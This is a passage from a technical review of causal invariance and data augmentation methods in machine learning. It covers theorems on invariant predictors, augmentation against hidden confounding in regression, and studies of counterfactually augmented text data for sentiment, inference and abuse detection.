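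Their next theorem connects invariance to accuracy in a new domain. Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution in the new domain, with the same causal graph and the same proportion of each label. The two may differ in the confounder or in how the data were selected. If the loss L is squared error or cross-entropy (the standard loss for classifiers), the invariant predictor f that minimises E_P[L(Y, f(X))] also minimises E_Q[L(Y, f(X))] among invariant predictors.

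In the anticausal case, the proof uses Bayes' rule. The best invariant prediction is the probability of the label given X*, which depends on two things:

P(Y | X*) ∝ P(X* | Y) · P(Y).

The second factor is the same in both domains by assumption. The first is the same because the link between nuisance and label doesn't affect what a cow looks like. The causal case with a confounder also requires that the association be purely spurious and that the effects of X* and the confounder on the label be additive.

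The best invariant model isn't always the best model, though. Suppose a wildlife camera has an unreliable flash, and an animal shows up in the picture only if it is present and the flash fires. A visible animal proves that one was there, however often the flash fails. But without the flash every picture would be black, so a model that is invariant to the flash has to give the same answer for every picture. Veitch and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that invariance can discard information that is useful in every domain. The habitats in the experiments by Gao and colleagues are a less extreme example.

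Invariance gives the best worst-case performance if the association between the nuisance factor and the label is purely spurious and each value of the nuisance factor occurs with more than one label. To prove this, we take any model that beats the invariant one by using the nuisance factor, and construct a domain in which the cases where it does better have a different label. The model does worse than the invariant one in that domain.

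### Stress tests on product reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery with BERT, a pretrained language model. They penalised the difference between the model's predictions for the two values of Z, either overall or separately within each label. They trained the model on only one version of each review and created second versions only for a stress test, to see whether the predictions changed.

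In the first test, the model had to predict whether a review gave a high rating. Z determined which of two meaningless suffixes was attached to common words such as "the", and the data were sampled so that suffix and rating were correlated. Because the suffix was added artificially, swapping it gave an exact counterfactual. The task is anticausal, since reviewers write the text to explain their rating. The penalty within each label reduced the share of predictions that flipped after a swap to 1.4%. With the overall penalty, the share fell no lower than 2.8%, and accuracy dropped when the penalty was strong enough to help.

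The second test used sentiment as the nuisance factor, with the star rating as a proxy. One model predicted whether readers had found a review helpful (causal), and another predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag (anticausal). The stress test swapped positive and negative adjectives. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap. In the tag task, the wrong penalty made predictions more sensitive than they were with no penalty.

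In a further experiment, sentiment and label agreed in 30% of the training examples and in up to 80% of the test examples. Models trained without a penalty lost accuracy sharply as agreement rose, and in the helpfulness task they ended up worse than chance. Models trained with the matching penalty lost less accuracy, but they were somewhat less accurate than the unpenalized models on data like the training set.

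These results support the theory, although Veitch and colleagues controlled the correlations themselves, for instance by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews in the helpfulness task. They found a similar pattern in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words often accompany contradictions because of how people wrote the sentences. The penalty within each label greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group, but the overall penalty did not help.

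### How many transformations are enough

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, need no record of the nuisance factor. They assume instead that we know some transformations that leave the causal features alone. Their model is

Y = m(g(X), η),

where g(X) is the causal feature and η is random noise independent of it. The functions m and g and the distribution of the noise are the same in every domain, but the inputs can otherwise vary freely.

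A transformation T is a causal invariant transformation if g(T(x)) = g(x) for every x. This condition is weaker than the intervention-augmentation equivariance of Ilse and colleagues, because the edited image doesn't have to match one that a camera could have taken. Wang and colleagues give rotations and flips of handwritten digits as examples, but rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, which violates their definition.

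They first prove that the best predictor based on g(X), learned from a single training domain, has the lowest possible worst-case loss over all domains. This is because the rest of the input carries no extra information in some domains, so no model can do better there than one that uses g(X).

In practice nobody has a formula for g. Their second theorem therefore replaces it with the set of all causal invariant transformations. The best predictor based on g(X) is a solution h of

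min over h, max over T, of E[L(h(T(X)), Y)],

where the average is over the training domain. For this predictor the transformations make no difference, so its worst loss equals its ordinary loss. For any other predictor, consider the transformation that replaces each image with one standard image that has the same causal feature. The predictor then receives only the causal feature, so it can't do better. If the problem has several solutions, however, the theorem doesn't guarantee that all of them are robust.

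Knowing every such transformation is unrealistic, but Wang and colleagues show that invariance to a suitable subset, which they call a causal essential set, is enough. A subset is suitable if applying its transformations one after another can turn any input into any other input with the same causal feature. An invariant model's prediction stays the same at each step, so it can depend only on the causal feature.

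For example, combining swaps of red with green and green with blue can produce all six orders of the colour channels. Repeating a one-degree rotation produces every rotation by a whole number of degrees. But no series of colour changes will turn a tilted digit upright, so a model can be invariant to colour and still rely on the angle.

This argument requires invariance at every input, including images outside the training data. Wang and colleagues propose penalizing the difference between the predictions for each training image and its transformed versions. If all the training digits are upright and the only transformation is a one-degree rotation, the penalty compares predictions at 0 and 1 degrees but never at 1 and 2 degrees. A small set of transformations that is enough in theory can therefore cover too little in training. Random rotations through the full circle avoid this problem.

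### What happens to a style variable that never changes

Augmentation is also central to self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels. A common method trains the network to give two altered copies of the same image similar representations, and different images dissimilar ones. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) examines what such a network learns.

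The theory assumes that a smooth, invertible function f generates an image x = f(c, s) from content variables c and style variables s. The augmented copy, x̃ = f(c, s̃), has the same content but a random subset of the style variables changed, which makes it a counterfactual version of the original image. The theory allows content to influence style, as when camels mostly stand on sand, so it covers the kind of correlation that creates shortcuts.

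Under these and some further technical conditions, the network's representation r(x) satisfies

r(x) = h(c), where h is invertible.

The representation contains all the information about content and none about style. This depends on both parts of the training objective. The first trains the network to give the same output to two copies of an image with different styles, which requires ignoring every style variable that changes. The second keeps the outputs of different images spread out, which prevents the network from discarding content too, for example by giving every image the same output.

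The theorem defines content as whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged, whether or not it matters for a later task. If the augmentation recolours digits but never rotates them, their angle counts as content and the network has to represent it. A classifier built on that representation can use the angle as a shortcut. Keeping the angle would help with the horses in PACS, where being upright is a useful cue.

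A similar result holds for training with labels. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (Xu, Zeng and Paisley, 2026) studies models that predict sound from video and may rely on an object's appearance instead of the event that makes the sound. When several nuisance factors, such as colour and texture, each perfectly predict the event in the training data, a model that is invariant to all but one can still rely entirely on that one without increasing its training loss. The paper's experiment with four nuisance factors agreed with this.

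### Whether a consistency penalty adds anything to augmentation

Most of these methods penalise differences between predictions, whereas ordinary augmentation just adds the edited copies to the training data with the same label. The two are closely related. Suppose a model predicts a for the original and b for the edited copy, and both have the label y. With squared error, the average loss is

½(a − y)² + ½(b − y)² = ((a + b)/2 − y)² + ((a − b)/2)².

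The last term is the variance of the two predictions, which Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen penalise. Ordinary augmentation therefore already includes a consistency penalty. With a separate penalty, we can enforce consistency more strongly or apply it to unlabelled examples.

Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches on synthetic data, using lists of numbers in place of video and sound. The data had eight events and eight appearances, and each event always had its own appearance in training. Each edited copy kept the event but had a randomly chosen new appearance. The table gives the average squared error in the predicted sound over five runs.

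| Training method | Appearance matches event | Appearance is random |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.0010 | 0.1827 |
| Originals and edited copies | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |
| Consistency penalty on predictions | 0.0010 | 0.0011 |
| Edited copies and consistency penalty | 0.0010 | 0.0011 |
| Consistency penalty on internal features | 0.0012 | 0.0140 |

Augmentation and the penalty on predictions gave statistically indistinguishable results, and combining them didn't help. Xu and colleagues conclude that the intervention on appearance matters but the form of the loss doesn't, at least when every example has a label.

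This was an easy test for augmentation because a moderate number of examples that break the correlation was enough to remove the shortcut, and augmentation supplies plenty. In a related experiment without any edits, the error on random appearances was only 0.0013 when half of the training examples had a randomly chosen appearance.

The penalty did better when labels were scarce, because it can also use videos whose correct sound is unknown. With labels for 2% of the examples, the error was 0.0036 with the penalty and 0.0055 with augmentation.

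Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen found a larger difference. In another version of the glasses experiment, they copied 5,000 photographs of people with glasses and gave each copy a new image quality from the same low range. Adding these copies to the training data left the error on the reversed test set at about 65%. With the variance penalty on each pair, the error fell to 13%.

The copies didn't help on their own because low quality was still linked to glasses. They did help when the penalty was applied, because the quality differed within each pair while the person and the glasses stayed the same. Adding greyscale copies of 250 elephant pictures to a set of elephants and horses had the same result. With grey horses and reddish-brown elephants in the test images, the network was wrong about half the time without the penalty and 30% of the time with it. On pictures with natural colours, the penalty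 raised the error from 24% to 30%.

So augmentation alone needs edits that break the correlation between nuisance and label, while a strong penalty can work with edits that only vary the nuisance. If the edits already randomize the nuisance and every example has a label, the penalty may add little.

It is less clear how well such penalties work on large existing models. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned MMAudio, which generates sound for real videos, with a penalty on changes caused by recolouring. Converting a video to greyscale changed the type of sound in 70.8% of cases before fine-tuning and 54.2% after. For rotated colours, the figure went from 62.5% to 63.9%. The model also became less sensitive to random noise and to playing the video backwards, which can change what we should hear. The penalty seems to have made the model less responsive to its input in general, without specifically removing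 its reliance on colour.

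## Augmentation against hidden confounding in regression

So far the aim has been to predict a label correctly in new settings. Regression is often used instead to estimate how much an outcome would change if we changed one of its causes, the treatment. A hidden confounder, one that nobody recorded, biases this estimate. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, argue that augmentation can reduce the bias without recording the confounder, as long as the alterations would not have changed the outcome.

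### Why ordinary regression gets the effect wrong

Suppose we want to know how much tutoring raises pupils' test scores. Family income also affects scores, but it is missing from the data. We do have the price of each pupil's laptop, which we assume has no effect on scores. In suitable units, with every variable measured from its average, let

tutoring = income + noise₁

laptop price = income + noise₂

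score = tutoring + income,

where income and the two noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The true effect of a unit of tutoring is 1, and the true effect of laptop price is 0.

A regression of scores on tutoring alone gives an effect of 1.5. Half of the variance in tutoring comes from income, so pupils with one more unit of tutoring have 0.5 more units of income on average, and the estimate includes the effect of that extra income as well as the effect of tutoring. If we add laptop price to the regression, the weights are 1.33 for tutoring and 0.33 for laptop price. Laptop price is a rough proxy for income, so some of income's effect moves from the tutoring weight to the laptop price weight.

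Schur, Kühne and colleagues (2026) explain in *Outstrumental Variable Regression* that hidden confounding usually leaves a causal effect undetermined unless we add assumptions. Their method needs data from several environments where the relationship between treatment and outcome differs, and it uses those differences to infer the form of the confounding. Akbar and colleagues assume instead that we know of some changes to the treatment that don't affect the outcome.

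### Changing the treatment but not the outcome

Write the data-generating process as

X = τ(C, N), Y = f(X) + ξ.

The mechanism τ produces the treatment X from the confounder C and noise N. The function f is the causal effect we want to estimate, and the residual ξ contains everything else that affects the outcome Y, including the confounder. An augmentation g is outcome-invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every x. Outcome invariance is close to the causal invariant transformations of Wang and colleagues. In the example, X consists of tutoring and laptop price, and any change to the laptop price is outcome-invariant.

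If shops actually added random surcharges and discounts to laptops, each pupil's treatment would be gX instead of X. The score would be f(gX) + ξ, which equals f(X) + ξ, the score we already recorded. Editing the recorded price and keeping the recorded score therefore gives exactly the data we would have collected after the intervention.

Akbar and colleagues call this a soft intervention because it replaces the mechanism τ with gτ, but X still depends on its causes. Richer families still buy more tutoring and, on average, more expensive laptops, so some confounding remains. The approach differs from that of Ilse and colleagues, who treat the image as an effect of the label. In their graph, changing the image doesn't change the label, so there would be no treatment effect to estimate.

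### How much the bias falls

In the linear case, f is a list of weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of X, and c = E[Xξ] measures how strongly each feature is correlated with the residual. Ordinary regression gives the weights

h = E[XXᵀ]⁻¹ E[XY] = f + Σ⁻¹c,

so its bias is Σ⁻¹c. Now add random noise G with covariance Σ_G to the treatment, only in directions that f ignores. Then f·(X + G) = f·X, so Y = f·(X + G) + ξ still holds. Since G is independent of ξ, the correlation c stays the same, while the covariance of the treatment grows to Σ + Σ_G. The new weights are

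h = f + (Σ + Σ_G)⁻¹c.

Akbar and colleagues measure the bias by the causal excess risk, (h − f)ᵀ Σ (h − f). This is the extra squared error we would make in predicting scores if we gave each pupil the tutoring and laptop of another pupil chosen at random. In the example, tutoring and laptop price each have variance 2, their covariance is 1, and c = (1, 1).

| Variance of noise added to laptop price | Weight on tutoring | Weight on laptop price | Causal excess risk | Squared distance from true weights |
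|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 1.48 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The causal excess risk falls by a quarter, and Akbar and colleagues prove that the noise never increases it. We can choose coordinates in which Σ is the identity matrix and Σ_G is diagonal with entries dᵢ ≥ 0. The noise then divides the i-th component of the bias by 1 + dᵢ, so no component grows.

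They conclude that practitioners can use outcome-invariant augmentations generously, since at worst these do no harm. But this guarantee covers only the error of the predictions as a whole. In the table, the weight on tutoring moves from 1.33 to 1.50, further from the truth, because the noise destroys the only proxy for income. Someone who only wanted the effect of tutoring would have done better without the augmentation.

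The augmentation makes no difference if it changes only features that ordinary regression already weights correctly. Suppose laptop price depended on tutoring instead of directly on income, with laptop price = tutoring + noise₂. Ordinary regression would give laptop price a weight of 0, and adding noise to it would change nothing. Akbar and colleagues instead state the condition as whether the altered features are correlated with the residual. That isn't quite right when features are correlated with each other, since laptop price is still correlated with income here.

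### Instrumental variables, and what an augmentation lacks

Economists often deal with hidden confounding by finding an instrumental variable, a source of variation in the treatment that has nothing to do with the confounder. A lottery for free tutoring would be an example. If winners get 0.4 units more tutoring than losers and score 0.4 units higher, the effect of tutoring is 0.4/0.4 = 1, whatever their families earn. Akbar and colleagues list four properties of an instrument Z:

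- Treatment relevance: Z is related to the treatment.
- Exclusion restriction: Z affects the outcome only through the treatment.
- Unconfoundedness: Z is independent of the residual ξ.
- Outcome relevance: Z is related to the outcome.

Many definitions, such as the one in *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations* (2026), include only the first three. The fourth usually follows from them, because a lottery that changes tutoring also changes scores if tutoring works.

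The random number G behind an augmentation has the first three properties of an instrument, because it changes the treatment, has no other route to the outcome, and is drawn by a computer independently of everything else. It lacks the fourth. The augmentation is valid because it leaves the outcome unchanged, but for the same reason G carries no information about the outcome and is not a proper instrument.

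Instrumental variable regression looks for a function h whose average prediction for each value of Z matches the average outcome:

E[Y | Z] = E[h(X) | Z].

When Z is the random surcharges, average scores are the same at every value of G, so the weight on laptop price in h must be 0. Any weight on tutoring satisfies the equation.

Akbar and colleagues therefore call G "IV-like" and add the ordinary regression error to choose among these solutions. IV-like regression minimises

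E[(Y − E[h(X) | G])²] + α · E[(Y − h(X))²],

where X is now the augmented treatment and α > 0 sets how much the ordinary error counts. In the linear case, the solution works out as

h = f + (Σ + (1 + 1/α)Σ_G)⁻¹c.

This is the formula for ordinary augmentation with the noise variance multiplied by 1 + 1/α. With noise of variance 1 and α = 1/8, IV-like regression gives exactly the third row of the table. It can't bring the excess risk below 0.50 or the weight on tutoring any closer to 1, however small α is.

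Akbar and colleagues describe the same result as a worst-case augmentation. They prove that IV-like regression minimises the largest prediction error an adversary could cause by shifting the treatment along the augmented directions. A smaller α allows larger shifts. For example, if the adversary can change laptop prices, those changes cause less error in a model that gives price little weight.

### If the outcome is not invariant

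Akbar and colleagues leave approximate and violated invariance to future work, but the linear case shows what goes wrong. Suppose we add noise to the tutoring records and keep the scores. If we had really changed the amount of tutoring, the scores would have changed too, so the edited data no longer match any intervention. The regression weights become

h = f + (Σ + Σ_G)⁻¹(c − Σ_G f).

The new term, −Σ_G f, pulls the weight on tutoring towards zero, because randomly altered tutoring records are a poor guide to scores.

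| Variance of noise added to tutoring | Weight on tutoring | Weight on laptop price | Causal excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 1.48 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A little noise happens to help, since confounding had inflated the weight on tutoring and the noise shrinks it. With more noise, the regression wrongly gives laptops a positive weight and tutoring none. IV-like regression makes this mistake worse because it acts like stronger noise. With noise of variance 1 and α = 1/8, it moves the result from the second row to the third and almost triples the excess risk.

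Good results therefore don't prove that an augmentation was outcome-invariant. We also can't check this from the data, because the recorded outcomes are the same whichever features we alter.

### Simulations and coloured digits

Akbar and colleagues first simulated a linear system with 32 treatment features and 2,048 observations, and redrew the true weights for each repetition. The augmentation added noise along all 31 directions that don't affect the outcome. They kept the augmented dataset the same size as the original, so any gain could not be due to extra data.

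The error of ordinary regression grew with the strength of the confounding. Augmentation reduced this error, and IV-like regression reduced it further. Instrumental variable regression without the ordinary regression error term was unstable and generally did badly. IV-like regression worked best at intermediate values of α and added little when the augmentation was very strong or very weak.

This test favored augmentation, because knowing all 31 irrelevant directions determines the true weights up to a single scale factor. With strong noise, only that factor is left to estimate. Akbar and colleagues also ran versions that augmented only a random subset of these directions, and report consistent results.

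Akbar and colleagues then tried Colored MNIST, treating the image as the treatment and the label as the outcome. On this reading, setting the image to a low digit gives label 1 with probability 0.25, and setting it to a high digit does so with probability 0.75, whatever the colour. Training with small random changes in hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position worked substantially better than ordinary training. IV-like regression did best overall when cross-validation chose α, though the best existing methods were close. As they acknowledge, cross-validation is an odd way to choose α because it tests the model on data in which the shortcut still works.

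### A real device with a known confounder

The other real-data test used 12 datasets from an optical device. A laptop screen shows images of 3 × 3 pixels, a webcam records them, and a light sensor in front of the screen produces a voltage. The task is to estimate how the image affects the voltage. The hidden confounder controls two small lamps, one shining on the webcam and the other on the sensor. Because the experimenters recorded the lamp settings, Akbar and colleagues could include them in a separate regression to estimate the true effect.

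The score is E/(E + E₀), where E is the squared error of the estimated effect and E₀ is the error of assuming the image has no effect. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The table gives averages over the 12 datasets, with standard errors of about 0.08 for most entries. For IV-like regression, the table shows the version that chooses α by estimating the overall size of the true weights.

| Augmentation | Ordinary regression | With augmentation | IV-like regression |
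|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and flips | 0.827 | 0.617 | 0.623 |
| Random reordering of pixels | 0.827 | 0.513 | 0.527 |
| Random noise on pixels | 0.827 | 0.707 | 0.639 |
| All of these | 0.823 | 0.513 | 0.509 |

Every augmentation clearly improved on ordinary regression. Akbar and colleagues also say that IV-like regression dominates plain augmentation, but their results don't support this. IV-like regression scored slightly worse with two of the four augmentations, and none of its advantages with the other two was significant.

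They compared these methods with several others that look for stable relationships across environments, including invariant risk minimisation and the method of Wang and colleagues. Most of these scored above 0.9 (lower is better), but they had to use the augmentation's random numbers in place of real environment labels. Invariant causal prediction, which searches for features whose relation to the outcome stays the same across environments, did much better, at 0.544 with rotations and flips. This was a significant improvement on plain augmentation.

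Assuming that the image has no effect gives a score of E₀/(E₀ + E₀) = 0.5, and no method in the comparison had a better average. Augmentation only improved the estimates from much worse than this baseline to about as good.

Shrinking all the weights towards zero would also move the score from 0.83 towards 0.5, so the improvement may have little to do with confounding. Adding random noise to the pixels probably helped partly by shrinking the weights. The noise had a tenth of the pixels' covariance, which in a purely linear model divides every weight by 1.1. The noise also isn't outcome-invariant if brighter pixels raise the voltage. However, two shrinkage methods designed for confounded data scored about 0.82, so shrinkage doesn't always produce the gain.

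Reordering the pixels has a better causal justification, because their order doesn't affect the voltage if the sensor responds only to the total light from the screen. Reordering was also the single augmentation that helped most.

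## Reviews and sentence pairs edited by people to flip the label

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) combines original examples with edits people made to flip the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid people to make these edits in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). Rotating an image or adding noise to a column of prices takes one line of code, but no formula turns a hostile film review into a friendly one while leaving the plot summary alone. The editors need to recognise what makes a review positive, but they don't need to know which features are spurious.

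### Instructions, checks and cost

Kaushik and colleagues excluded the longest fifth of the film reviews in a standard IMDb dataset, then drew 2,500 from the rest, half of them positive. Through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, they asked two workers in the United States to revise each one. The revised text had to fit the opposite label, stay coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. In one review, an editor changed "one of the worst ever scenes" in a sports film to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Other editors put sarcastic quotation marks around praise, or wrote that a setting was "supposed to be" fantastic.

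The researchers inspected the revisions over four weeks and rejected about 2%. They approved neither version for 60 reviews, which left 2,440 pairs, 1,707 of them for training.

Two editors of the same review rarely made the same changes. Both altered only about a quarter of the word positions that either one altered, and about a sixth in the longest reviews. Each revision is therefore one of many possible counterfactuals and probably changes only some of the causal features. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* examines this weakness.

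The second dataset covers natural language inference (NLI), in which a model classifies whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Kaushik and colleagues took 2,500 of the 570,000 pairs in SNLI. Workers revised the hypothesis once for each of the two other labels, then did the same with the premise, producing four revisions per pair. For example, given a premise that students are in a lecture hall, a worker changed "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field". Three other workers checked each label. After the researchers discarded about 9% of the data, 2,266 originals and 9,064 revisions remained.

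In pilot studies, revising a review took about five minutes, and revising a sentence took about four. The workers earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and the whole study cost $10,778.

### Testing on the other version

The table gives accuracy on original and revised test reviews for two of the five models that Kaushik and colleagues tried. One is a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that gives each word a weight. The other is BERT, released in 2018.

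| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,414 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

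An SVM trained on the original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones, and one trained on the revised reviews did almost as badly on the originals. BERT's accuracy fell much less. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT was pretrained on a wider range of text, in which the spurious patterns may not have held. Training on both versions gave good accuracy on both.

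The SVM's weights help explain this. When trained on either version alone, the SVM gave high weights to words such as "horror", which was associated with negative originals, and "romantic", which was associated with positive ones. If editors flip every label but leave such a word in place, the word stops predicting the label once both versions are in the training set, just as the grass did when cows and camels swapped places. Kaushik and colleagues found that these words lost their predictive weight in the combined data.

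They explain this by saying that editors never changed such words, but that can't be true of their whole list. It includes "even", which was among the words editors most often removed when they made a review positive, and also among those they most often inserted.

The words that editors left unchanged gave models a fairly weak shortcut to the label. When Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the training reviews, the SVM and two other models still reached 58% to 60% accuracy on complete test reviews. BERT reached only 49%, so it learned nothing useful from the remaining text.

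Accuracy on revised reviews probably overstates the benefit of CAD, because the test reviews came from the same editing procedure as the training reviews. The SVM scored 91.2% when trained and tested on revised reviews and 80.0% when trained and tested on originals, so the revisions were easier to classify. Editors seem to have relied on a small set of words, with "great", "good", "best" and "amazing" among their most common additions to negative reviews. BERT could also tell revised reviews from originals 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Tests on unedited text avoid this problem.

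### Comparisons with the same number of examples

Adding a revision of every review also doubles the training set. To find out whether the edits help more than additional unedited reviews would, we have to compare the combined set with an equally large set of original reviews.

Kaushik and colleagues trained five sentiment models on a combined set of original and edited film reviews, and again on the same number of original reviews alone. On Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, the models trained on the combined set were more accurate in 14 of 15 cases. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. The largest gain was nearly 17 points, for a recurrent network on Amazon reviews. On original film reviews, BERT and the SVM did one or two points worse with the combined set, and the other three models did slightly better.

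For NLI, the main results concern BERT on SNLI and its revisions.

| Training pairs | Original | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 originals | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| The same originals and their revisions (8,330) | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The third row shows that CAD lowered the score on ordinary pairs by about four points, although the first two rows alone suggest that it helps everywhere. Revised premises are the only column where even 500,000 originals could not make up for the missing edits.

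That column tests a known shortcut, guessing the label from the hypothesis without reading the premise. A network trained only on the hypotheses from the full SNLI training set was right 69% of the time, against 35% for always choosing the most common label. Its accuracy was 60% when trained on 8,300 originals and only 44% when trained on the same amount of CAD. When editors revise a premise and keep the hypothesis, the same hypothesis appears with three different labels, so a guess based on the hypothesis alone can't be right for all three.

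### No better generalisation in language inference

Weakening this shortcut didn't make models more accurate on new sources of text. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, separately on the same 8,300 pairs of CAD, on five samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. They used 20 training runs per dataset and tested the models on MNLI, whose premises come from ten other sources.

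Training on CAD gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain over the originals to more varied language, though they show only that variety and performance rose together. The originals contained 21,500 different four-word sequences, CAD 42,500 and the ordinary pairs 60,200. CAD had fewer than the ordinary pairs because five versions of one sentence pair share more words than five unrelated pairs.

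However, MNLI is a poor test of the benefit of removing a shortcut, because it shares SNLI's link between negation and contradiction. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, found that 407 of the 461 uses of "no" in the hypotheses of an MNLI sample were in contradictions. Relying on negation words therefore helps a model's accuracy on MNLI too. By contrast, a word like "horror" is little help in classifying an Amazon review of a kitchen appliance, which may be one reason CAD did better in the sentiment tests.

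Huang and colleagues also used a test in which the negation shortcut fails. It adds "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis, which introduces a negation word without changing any label. Models trained on CAD did worse on this test than models trained on the ordinary pairs, and even worse than models trained on the 1,700 originals, although CAD should help here if the causal account is right. Huang and colleagues speculate that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Word counts from Kaushik and colleagues fit this explanation: "no" is among the ten words that editors most often inserted when they turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction.

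On most of the other diagnostic tests, CAD and the same amount of ordinary data gave similar results.

### When an edit is cheaper than a new example

Comparing datasets of equal size is fair if an edit costs as much as a new example, but if edits are cheaper, the same money buys more of them. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) studied this in *More Bang for Your Buck* using BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Crowdworkers changed up to about four words in each question, usually to reverse the answer, and other workers checked the edits. This expanded about 4,000 questions to 17,000.

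Let r be the cost of an edit as a fraction of the cost of a new question, and c the number of questions in each group, counting the original. With a budget of b new questions, the number of groups C that we can afford follows from

b = (1 + (c − 1)r) · C.

With groups of four, a budget of 1,500 yields 375 groups, or 1,500 questions, if each edit uses as much of the budget as a new question (r = 1). It yields about 2,140 questions at r = 0.6 and 3,000 at r = 1/3. The same budget spent on unrelated questions always yields 1,500.

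Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on sets of questions grouped with their edited versions. When they fixed the number of questions at about 3,700, group size made no difference on two of three test sets. When they instead fixed the number of groups at 1,000, which treats edits as costing nothing, larger groups gave higher accuracy. Edits became worthwhile when editing a question cost about 0.6 times as much as writing a new one. At that ratio, the paper reports gains of 9% on questions edited by experts and 4.5% on a different set of questions, although the caption of its results gives 3% to 5%.

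When the datasets are the same size, this study agrees with Huang and colleagues, who cite it as evidence against CAD, while Khashabi and colleagues present it as evidence in favour. The two groups differ mainly in how much they expect an edit to cost.

The edited questions may have helped because they were hard rather than because they came in matched groups, since the workers had to keep editing until a RoBERTa model was unsure of the answer. The generalisation test also had only 260 questions, so a gain of five percentage points amounts to 13 questions.

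Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and guessed that a new one might cost $0.60. Bowman and colleagues measured the time for NLI. Professional annotators either wrote three hypotheses from scratch, one for each label, or edited text supplied to them. Both took three to four minutes per premise, so editing saved no time. The task differed slightly from making CAD, because the annotators started from unlabelled text and didn't have to reverse an existing label.

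Workers writing new hypotheses took three to four minutes for a set of three, or little more than a minute each, while the workers of Kaushik and colleagues took about four minutes to revise one sentence. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed in training and experience, but it suggests that a label-flipping edit can take longer than writing a new NLI example.

Bowman and colleagues also collected 8,500 training pairs by each method. A model that read only the hypothesis scored 58% when trained and tested on hypotheses written from scratch, but 40% on hypotheses edited from text copied from the premise, so editing had removed much of the shortcut. But when they trained RoBERTa on each set and then on eight other language tasks, its average score was 69.6 with the edited data, 72.2 with the data written from scratch, and 67.3 without any NLI training. Writing from scratch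 seems to have supplied something useful along with the shortcuts, perhaps more varied language.

### Sexism and hate speech

CAD has a better record at finding abusive posts on new platforms. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) kept the training set the same size by replacing part of the original data with edited examples. They used the film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues, a hate-speech dataset with edits by experts, and a sexism dataset with edits by crowdworkers. The table gives BERT's F1 scores, averaged over the two classes. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

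| Task | Same source, originals | Same source, CAD | New source, originals | New source, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

In all three tasks, models trained with CAD did worse on data from the training source and better on data from elsewhere. We would expect this if CAD had removed shortcuts that work only in the training source. A simpler logistic regression model showed the same pattern. When it was trained on the originals alone, its 20 most important words included "script" for sentiment and "football" for sexism. With CAD, more of the top 20 were emotional words for sentiment, gendered words for sexism and slurs for hate speech, which Sen and colleagues regard as the features that should matter.

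Whether gendered words should affect a model's judgment of sexism is debatable. The sexism data came from Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020). *Call me sexist, but* combined tweets with statements from psychological questionnaires and had crowdworkers make the sexist ones harmless with minimal edits. One worker changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport". This flips the label, but it also gives the model a pair of sentences whose only difference is that the sexist one mentions women.

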